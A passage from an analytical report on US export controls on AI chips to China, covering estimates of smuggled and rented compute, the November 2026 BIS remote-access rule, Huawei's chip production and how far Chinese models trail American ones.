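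Del Sozzo's comparison of the B300 with the H20 gives *k* = 5.16. With hardware improving 49 percent a year, a buyer of H20s would be 4.1 years behind in computing. In capability, the buyer would be about 13 months behind if algorithms improved threefold a year and 9 months behind if they improved sixfold. For a buyer of H200s, with *k* = 2.57, the capability delays would be about 8 and 5 months.

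If the H20 buyer's hardware did not improve at all (*u* = 0), its delays would lengthen to 18 and 11 months, and they would grow with each later generation of models as unrestricted buyers moved to better chips. Keeping the TPP limit fixed therefore does more to preserve the delay than the first calculation implies.

A lead can be large even when the delay is short. If algorithms improve faster, the rival catches up with any given model sooner, but the leader also improves more in each month of delay. A rival with the same budget and *k* = 5.16 still has less than a fifth of the leader's compute, however good the algorithms become. This gap could decide a contest in which the better model wins, but make little difference to a task that last year's models already do well enough.

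These trends weaken denial more than the other aims of the controls. At the middle rates of algorithmic progress, a hundredfold shortage of training compute keeps a rival from a particular capability for about two years, and publishing a model's weights can end that delay within months. Controls can limit uses that need many chips for longer, such as training the newest models and serving millions of users. For those uses, *k* depends on whether the rival is limited to legal chips at home or can also smuggle in better ones and rent them abroad.

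## Smuggled chips and rented computing

Chinese companies that want better chips than they can legally buy have used smuggled ones or rented access to chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia. Smuggling always broke American law, but renting appeared to be legal until November 2026, when BIS issued a rule restricting it.

### Estimates of the smuggled total

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that about 140,000 reached China in 2024, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers simulated the trade many times, each time drawing uncertain quantities, such as order size, at random from plausible ranges.

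They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stock claims implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers considered these figures patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise openly because Chinese law does not forbid the trade.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, one from chips leaving the legal supply chain and one from chips reaching users in China. The two should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's 8-bit speed with an H100's, so a newer chip counts as more than one H100.

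To estimate how many chips left the legal supply chain, Epoch AI added up the cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It assumed, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, that these were roughly a quarter of the total, although anything from 10 to 80 percent seemed plausible. That would put the total at about 1.1 million, but Epoch AI also allowed for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, which lowered its median estimate to 530,000.

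Epoch AI estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (204 to 12,000), then adding chips that bypassed the dealers. This method gave a median of 700,000, and the two methods combined gave 660,000.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, had made a similar estimate. This table uses Epoch AI's summary of all three.

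| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% interval, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The last two estimates differ mainly because of their assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, while Zakaria assumed more H100s.

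The estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, Epoch AI took parts of its dealer model from CNAS, and all three depend heavily on press investigations. Epoch AI also averaged the results of its two simulations, which narrows the interval. The narrower interval is justified only if the simulations' errors are mostly unrelated, but the same chips probably appear in both.

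Customs records provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the difference was all smuggled servers, at prices like those in the largest prosecution, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. But trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

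C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found diverted chips in six months of government records. It believes its count is almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

### Prosecutions and enforcement

In the largest prosecution, the U.S. Justice Department charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, but other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million. Another American case, against Hao Global, ended in a plea agreement covering 1,776 H100s. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the alleged volume.

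The Supermicro case accounts for half of the computing on Epoch AI's list of twelve cases. Allegations against Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, account for another two-fifths. The known total therefore depends mostly on two cases, and another as large as either would raise it by 40 or 50 percent.

Prosecutions usually reveal more about past smuggling than customs seizures do, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier sales. But prosecutions are slow. BIS had stopped some Supermicro shipments to the intermediary company well before the public learned of the case. An indictment also gives little information about who is using the chips now.

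CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three cases reported in the press, more than twice the roughly $55 million a year that BIS had to enforce all export controls. That enforcement budget had shrunk after inflation, even though the controls on Russia and on AI chips had given BIS much more work. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million.

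CNAS argued that better enforcement would probably pay for itself, because several of the 2024 cases could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. It also proposed giving informants a share of any penalty. A similar program for securities fraud had helped the government collect at least $7 billion since 2011.

### How much computing the smuggled chips provide

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing at the end of 2025. The estimate's uncertainty interval implies a share between a fifth and somewhat more than half. Legal imports and Chinese production supplied the rest, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling therefore increased China's computing by roughly 55 percent and raised China's share of the world total from about 5.5 to 8.5 percent.

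The smuggled chips, equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, would fill about 13 clusters of 50,000 H100s each (range 6 to 32), or 40 clusters the size of the one on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. But Epoch AI notes that xAI, one leading American developer, owned about the same amount of computing power at the end of 2025.

In the 1990s, a few smuggled computers could give a weapons laboratory the computing power that the controls were meant to deny it. The 16 IBM machines at Arzamas-16 were useful regardless of how many others the United States had kept out of Russia. By contrast, a developer training a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of chips in one place. Dealers in China described orders of 200 to 2,400 chips, and even 2,400 H100s would be a seventh of Meta's cluster. The Supermicro servers could have equipped a much larger site, but only if the same buyer got most of them.

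Even if Chinese developers could pool all the smuggled chips, the gain in time would be modest. Hardware improves 49 percent a year and algorithms improve threefold, so 55 percent more computing brings a given capability forward by about three and a half months, or about seven months at the top of Epoch AI's interval.

For an individual buyer, smuggling has weakened the controls much more. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so *k* in the delay formula is between 1.5 and 2. At the same rates of progress, the delay in capability is three to six months, compared with 13 months for a company that buys H20s. In September 2024, the Financial Times reported, in an article CNAS cites, that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. The controls have therefore restrained China mainly by limiting how many good chips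 its companies can get, and less by raising the price of each one.

### Why the rules did not cover renting

A Chinese company that rents computing in Malaysia sends its data there and gets a trained model back, while the chips stay in Malaysia. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was outside the regulations because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

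An October 2023 rule came closer to covering the practice. It required a license to send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. This clearly applied to a Chinese company's own foreign data center, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance that confirmed it. But the rule did not specify whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that rented it from someone else.

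Data centers in Southeast Asia expanded to meet the demand. The National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, with imports far out of proportion to the size of their economies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have relied mainly on rented Nvidia chips in the region to train their most advanced models.

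According to the Carnegie analysis, BIS could have restricted renting earlier by attaching conditions to chip licenses, but had not done so. Officials may not yet have seen renting as an urgent threat. Such conditions also apply only when a shipment needs a license, and after May 2025 BIS was not enforcing the worldwide license requirement that would have covered most of these shipments.

The Institute for Progress estimated that rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarized by Singh (2026) in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. At a quarter, China would rent one chip for every three it has at home. Even if its domestic stock had not grown since 2025, that would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as smugglers had brought in.

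These figures are uncertain because cloud companies rarely disclose their customers. The supply of computing for rent is certainly large enough. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent, though many of those are in the United States or allied countries.

Governments can control rented chips more easily than smuggled ones. A provider can cancel a contract and rent the chips to another customer, whereas officials have little hope of recovering a smuggled server from China. But after a cancellation, the customer still keeps any model it has already trained.

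### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed rents computing in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, to Chinese companies, and American authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

The main public evidence is a gap between Megaspeed's imports and its inventory. Press investigations cited by Epoch AI found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion or more, by November 2025. When Nvidia cataloged the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. C4ADS adds that Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

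The 50,000 missing processors could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not count, so their absence does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI therefore included the possibility that none of them reached China. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* reported in July 2025 that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said there was "no evidence" of AI chips being diverted, though he was speaking generally and not about Megaspeed.

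Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also faced criticism because his department had not put the company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The resignation and the criticism do not establish where the chips went.

The case shows why officials have trouble distinguishing renting from smuggling. A company with many Chinese cloud customers has a plausible reason to buy tens of thousands of accelerators, so officials cannot tell from a large order alone that some of the chips are bound for China.

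### The rule of November 16, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026. According to the official text, the rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, which was scheduled for November 19. Holland & Knight confirms that date.

The rule requires licenses for five countries where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The exemption for American companies requires monthly reporting, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials had been drafting controls on Malaysia and Thailand since at least July 2025, so Chinese companies and their suppliers had well over a year's warning.

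For foreign data centers that supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, the rule imposes these duties:

- Exporters must get a license if they know that their chips are going to such a data center.
- They must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether Chinese owners control any of them. If the data center cannot or will not provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.
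- A data center that begins supplying this much computing after its chips arrive must get a license itself.
- Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get one, until February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future purchases.

The control also covers indirect use, such as when a customer in a third country trains a model for a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips installed before the rule can therefore need a new authorization if their use changes.

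The exemption for recommendation systems is narrow. A company could use it to rent chips for recommending videos, but not if it also trained a chatbot on those chips. The exporter must report the arrangement.

The threshold is low compared with what leading developers use. The 760 or so H100s it allows could perform roughly 10²⁵ operations in a year at 40 percent of their rated speed. That is about 20 times the computing used to train Covenant-72B, but only a fiftieth of that used to train Grok 4. The rule adds together data centers that work as a single system, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by combining several small ones. The supercomputer limits of the 1990s had no such provision.

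ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that without customer checks of this kind, the United States could not know how its chip policies were being circumvented. The 1990s rules also left exporters to judge their buyers, but under the new rules an exporter gains less from ignorance, because it has to assume the worst if a buyer doesn't answer its questions.

The rule covers chips outside the United States, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the country, which Carnegie identifies as a separate loophole. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent outside the United States because American authorities can gather intelligence more easily there. If renting elsewhere becomes harder, more of them may accept that risk.

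WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has legal authority for everything in the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly extend its powers to cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered chips if a Chinese company bought them or remotely used more than half of their computing. It has told companies that violated that requirement to report themselves. Companies that relied on its earlier advice about cloud services have reason to object.

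Foreign governments will determine much of what BIS can see. BIS has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or stricter chip controls. Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could compare the two figures to spot a site using far too little power to run all the chips it had imported.

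### Verifying a chip's location

American inspectors in the 1990s had to visit exported computers in person, and in China they needed the government's permission. Inspectors could instead verify an AI chip's location over a network.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip returns it with a digital signature made with a secret key stored inside, and the server times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and must go both ways, so a chip that replies in *t* milliseconds is at most 150 × *t* kilometers away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China, which is over 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A slower reply does not show that the chip is farther away, because network delays could also have caused it.

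CNAS recommends software for this purpose and suggests that BIS require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are outside China. BIS could make this a license condition without a new law. It has had more opportunity to do so since November, because most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore now need licenses.

The Chip Security Act would require location tracking, but it was not yet law as of early December 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes smuggling as rampant.

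Regular location checks could make diversion much easier to detect. If a chip stopped responding, BIS could identify its exporter and last owner within days. At present, it may learn of a diversion from a news report a year later. In the 1990s, inspectors fell far behind on their visits, and a computer could be moved the day after they left.

But a missing reply could also mean that a chip was broken, switched off or disconnected. Officials would still have to investigate on a small budget, and they could not retrieve a chip that had already reached China. The checks would also not cover chips sold without the software unless their owners installed it, which a smuggler's customer would not do. And they depend on each chip's key staying secret, even from an owner with years of physical access to the chip.

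Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass every check even if a Chinese company were renting it, so BIS would still depend on data centers to identify their customers.

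## Chinese chip production and the performance of Chinese models

China's own accelerators are not subject to American licensing, location checks or customer screening. They matter for the lower bound of controllability because Goodman and colleagues counted a restricted country's own machines as well as uncontrollable Western ones. In 1995 the restricted countries' machines were too slow to affect the lower bound. Chinese accelerators are now good enough to raise it, although Chinese factories make far too few to replace Nvidia's.

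### From imported processors to homemade ones

In 1978 China's National Defense Science and Technology University set out to build an equivalent of the American Cray-1 supercomputer. The second machine in its series, finished in 1992, had four processors and ran at 400 million operations per second. India's Param 8600, built the same year from purchased Western processors, had a peak speed almost four times as high. Goodman and colleagues took this as evidence that a country could develop advanced computers without a strong chip industry.

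The AI rules are meant to close that shortcut by restricting the processors, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the tools for making both. Huawei designs China's leading accelerators, the Ascend chips, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes a growing share of them.

For several years Huawei got around the controls by secretly buying foreign parts. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (single pieces of silicon) made by TSMC in Taiwan, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Chinese firms also bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI cites a teardown showing that Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Much of what has been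 counted as Chinese chip production so far has therefore been the assembly of foreign parts.

### How many accelerators China makes

ChinaTalk estimated how many accelerators each Chinese company had sold by early 2026 and converted them to H100-equivalents using their rated 8-bit speed.

| Maker | Chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (910C) | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
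| Huawei (910B) | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Baidu | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |
| Total | 2.4 million | 904,000 | 0.37 |

ChinaTalk's 90 percent interval for the total is 560,000 to 1.1 million. The count is based on the makers' own specifications, which few outsiders have tested.

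Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the edge of Epoch AI's uncertainty interval. Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*) would add about 130,000 H100-equivalents at the conversion rate in the table.

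Other estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, put Huawei's own plan for 2026 at up to 1.6 million dies, including inventory. Huawei's main chips use two dies each, so that would be enough for about 800,000 chips. The Wall Street Journal has since reported a target of 1.5 million chips, which agrees with Epoch AI.

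### Yield, lithography and memory

Chipmakers lose some dies to random defects, and large dies are more likely to contain one. If a process leaves *D* defects per square centimeter, the share of working dies of area *A* is roughly *e*^(−*DA*). The dies in Huawei's 910C are about 665 square millimeters, and those in its successor, the Ascend 950, are about 400. With 0.3 defects per square centimeter (a number chosen for illustration), 14 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 30 percent of the smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because it could no longer count on TSMC, whose process has fewer defects than SMIC's.

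Because its dies are smaller, the newer 950 is roughly a third slower than the 910C at 8-bit arithmetic. It has about half the H100's 8-bit speed. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 8,000, still well above the American export limit of 4,800.

Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. Epoch AI expects this roughly twofold gap to last through 2030. SMIC is also slower than TSMC. JP Morgan estimates that a finished Huawei Ascend chip takes around eight months to make, compared with about three for a similar chip at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

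Even so, the main limit is now the supply of HBM rather than processor dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC's advanced lines could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows the HBM shortage. The last column applies the conversion rates above.

| Chip | Number | Likely source of memory | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
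|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Huawei uses the 950PR to work around its shortage of HBM. During inference, a model first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its answer, which depends more on memory speed. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first stage and saves its HBM for the 950DT, which has 2.5 times the 950PR's memory bandwidth.

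The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Epoch AI assumes it comes mainly from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. If CXMT's production is still small, Huawei will have little to replace its foreign stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year.

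### Linking weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking more of them, much as engineers did in the 1990s. In this table, the link speed is the rate at which one chip can send data. The last column again uses 8-bit speed.

| System | Chips | Link speed per chip | Available | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Now | 180 |
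| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Now | 300 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | Planned for late 2026 | 4,100 |

The SuperPoD's link speed is not directly comparable with Nvidia's slightly lower figure. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at once. Huawei cannot build such a network for 8,192 chips, so it groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can send one terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip crosses several shared links that may be congested. The system should work best on jobs that programmers can arrange so that most messages stay local. Huawei has not published measurements of the system's performance on other jobs.

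Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, appears to use more electricity than Nvidia chips would need for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and other evidence that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and that its computers use 170 megawatts. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An actual H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, and a Blackwell rack needs about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

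For each H100-equivalent, Horinger uses three times as much electricity as a Blackwell rack, which would add about $1,250 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI puts Horinger's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, so the extra electricity is a fairly small part of the expense, and a country with plenty of power can accept it. The site's size is a better indication of China's difficulty, since Horinger has only 7 percent of the computing power of the largest AI data center in the United States, according to Epoch AI.

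Software is another weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei reportedly sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The software may improve as more Chinese developers use it and report bugs.

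### China's share of the world's AI computing

Estimates of China's share range from about 5 to 14 percent, mostly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled or rented ones | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, from customs records and Chinese production | About 10% |
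| ChinaTalk, 2026 | All chips in China, including smuggled ones, plus chips rented elsewhere | 14% |

The first estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which found that Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. The October estimate puts the American share at 72 percent. ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 1.8 million of them inside China. A second ChinaTalk writer independently reached nearly the same total by estimating how much computing Chinese models need.

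A Chinese official said in a speech that the country had 1,590,000 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) of AI computing at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, roughly in line with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone used 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

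China's share of the world's AI chip output will probably fall. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the number of chips Huawei makes is only doubling each year. Epoch AI forecasts that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 will be about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise that to 11 percent.

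Epoch AI's forecast also suggests that the HBM controls are the tightest restriction now and that the lithography controls will become more important later. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China can make for Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200-fold. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold as CXMT expands, while the gap in computing per gigabyte grows to ninefold. The total gap would still be about 100-fold, but Huawei's weaker processors would account for much more of it.

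The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes an even stronger claim, that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, this is plausible only if the claim is limited to chips with Chinese-made HBM, because a hundredfold increase in Huawei's total AI chip production would take it far past Nvidia's current output.

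Huawei sounds much more confident in its forecasts. In September it told customers that it would release the Ascend 960DT in early 2027, months ahead of schedule, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. It also said that each yearly generation would roughly double the computing power of the last, and that customers would soon be able to link as many as 100,000 chips. The bank Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86 percent of China's AI chips by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, as reported in Taiwan by 田 in *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*. This forecast and Epoch AI's could both be right, because Chinese chipmakers can dominate a home market that is short of chips and largely closed to Nvidia.

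### What Chinese accelerators could train

Horinger's chips alone put the lower bound of controllability much higher than gaming cards do. Running for 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than half the operations used to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, and about 9,000 times as many as were used to train Pluralis-8B, the model trained mainly on gaming cards.

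The calculation rests on optimistic assumptions about Huawei's software, and Horinger's chips are 910Bs and 910Cs, many of which probably contain foreign parts. But the 240,000 chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026 would have about one and a half times Horinger's computing power. If Huawei can make them and link them reliably, China could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 without imported accelerators or memory. By late 2026, the largest American training runs would use roughly 16 times as much computation as Horinger could perform in 100 days, assuming they have kept growing fivefold a year.

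China already makes chips faster than the American limit of 4,800 TPP, so the limit falls below the 1995 rule's lower bound. But that rule concerned single machines, and AI developers need accelerators by the tens of thousands. Chinese factories can't yet supply nearly enough of them. Although denying China one more H200 achieves little, selling it a million would more than double the computing power it has from its own industry.

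### How far Chinese models trail

The main argument that the controls have failed is that Chinese models are only slightly behind American ones. By Epoch AI's measures, the best open-weight models, several of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Singh reports that observers saw Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, as a major step toward closing the gap.

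According to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by the statistics website *US vs China*, the gap between the top American and Chinese models fell from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in early 2023 to 2.7. The gap would narrow somewhat on any test with a maximum score, so a lag in months is a better measure.

A short lag is compatible with a large shortage of computing. Suppose the leader has *k* times as much training compute as its rival, both sides' compute grows at a continuous rate *g*, and algorithms improve at a rate *r*. The rival's models then trail by

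ln *k* / (*r* + *g*)

years. ChinaTalk's total for China is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so a Chinese developer with a tenth of it would have about a sixth as much computing power as OpenAI. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve three- to sixfold, a sixfold disadvantage produces a lag of only six to eight months. The measured lags are about that long or somewhat shorter. Nobody outside China knows how its companies divide the chips, however, and a developer with more than a tenth would have a smaller disadvantage.

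The controls seem to have had more effect on how widely Chinese companies can offer their models. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) notes that DeepSeek had to limit access to its service after the success of its R1 model, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, although lower prices may explain part of the gap. Huawei has sold very few accelerators abroad, and its executive Xu Zhijun said in September that it could spare only small test quantities for other countries.

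AI Frontiers also cites reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips were idle. It suggests that state-owned companies bought chips for political reasons and ran their data centers badly. A developer who needs a large, reliable cluster cannot use idle chips in a badly run data center, so developers could face a shortage even while many chips sat idle.

### DeepSeek's training costs

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known example of a Chinese developer training a strong model with limited computing power. In a December 2024 technical report, the company estimated that the final training run cost $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of H800 time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The estimate excludes salaries and, as the company noted, earlier research and experiments. The run used 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $51 million to buy at $25,000 each.

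The low cost does reflect good engineering. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier. If algorithms improve three- to sixfold a year, five months of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. But the comparison makes V3 look better than it should, because Llama 3.1 used an unusually large amount of compute.

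V3 is weak evidence about the current controls. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies legally bought about 116,000 of them, so training V3 needed less than 2 percent of that supply. V3 therefore shows how much the 2022 rule allowed, but not what DeepSeek could have done with only H20s or Ascend chips.

Chatham House argues from DeepSeek's example that Chinese laboratories adapt to hardware shortages by using memory better and training on synthetic data. But American laboratories can copy those methods, many of which DeepSeek published.

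### What developers and chipmakers say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." A Tencent executive warned in 2025 that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI by limiting services or raising their cost. Companies may exaggerate a shortage to win government support or a change in American policy, but chip prices support their claims. Chinese companies have paid smugglers up to twice the normal price for Nvidia chips, and Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT by 60 percent, citing scarce components.

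Huawei's public statements are less consistent. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported a claim in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. A year later, Xu said that demand in China far exceeded supply and that accelerators, memory and optical parts were all scarce. Huawei is trying to win customers from Nvidia, so it has good reason to say the restrictions have been overcome and little reason to invent a shortage.

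Claims about which chips trained a particular model are harder to judge, because outsiders can't identify the hardware from the finished weights.

- Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips.
- The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats it as an open question whether this is technically plausible.
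- DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027. It also plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimate of all the 950DTs Huawei will make in 2026, but only to run its models.

Meituan's cluster would have been big enough to train a large model. At the conversion rates for the 950 and 910C, 50,000 Huawei chips would equal 25,000 to 38,000 H100s, and Meta used about 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. It is less clear whether so many Chinese chips can work together for weeks without failing. The Straits Times reported in September that leading Chinese laboratories still trained mostly on Nvidia chips and used Chinese ones mainly to run the finished models.

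### Why the results cannot settle the argument

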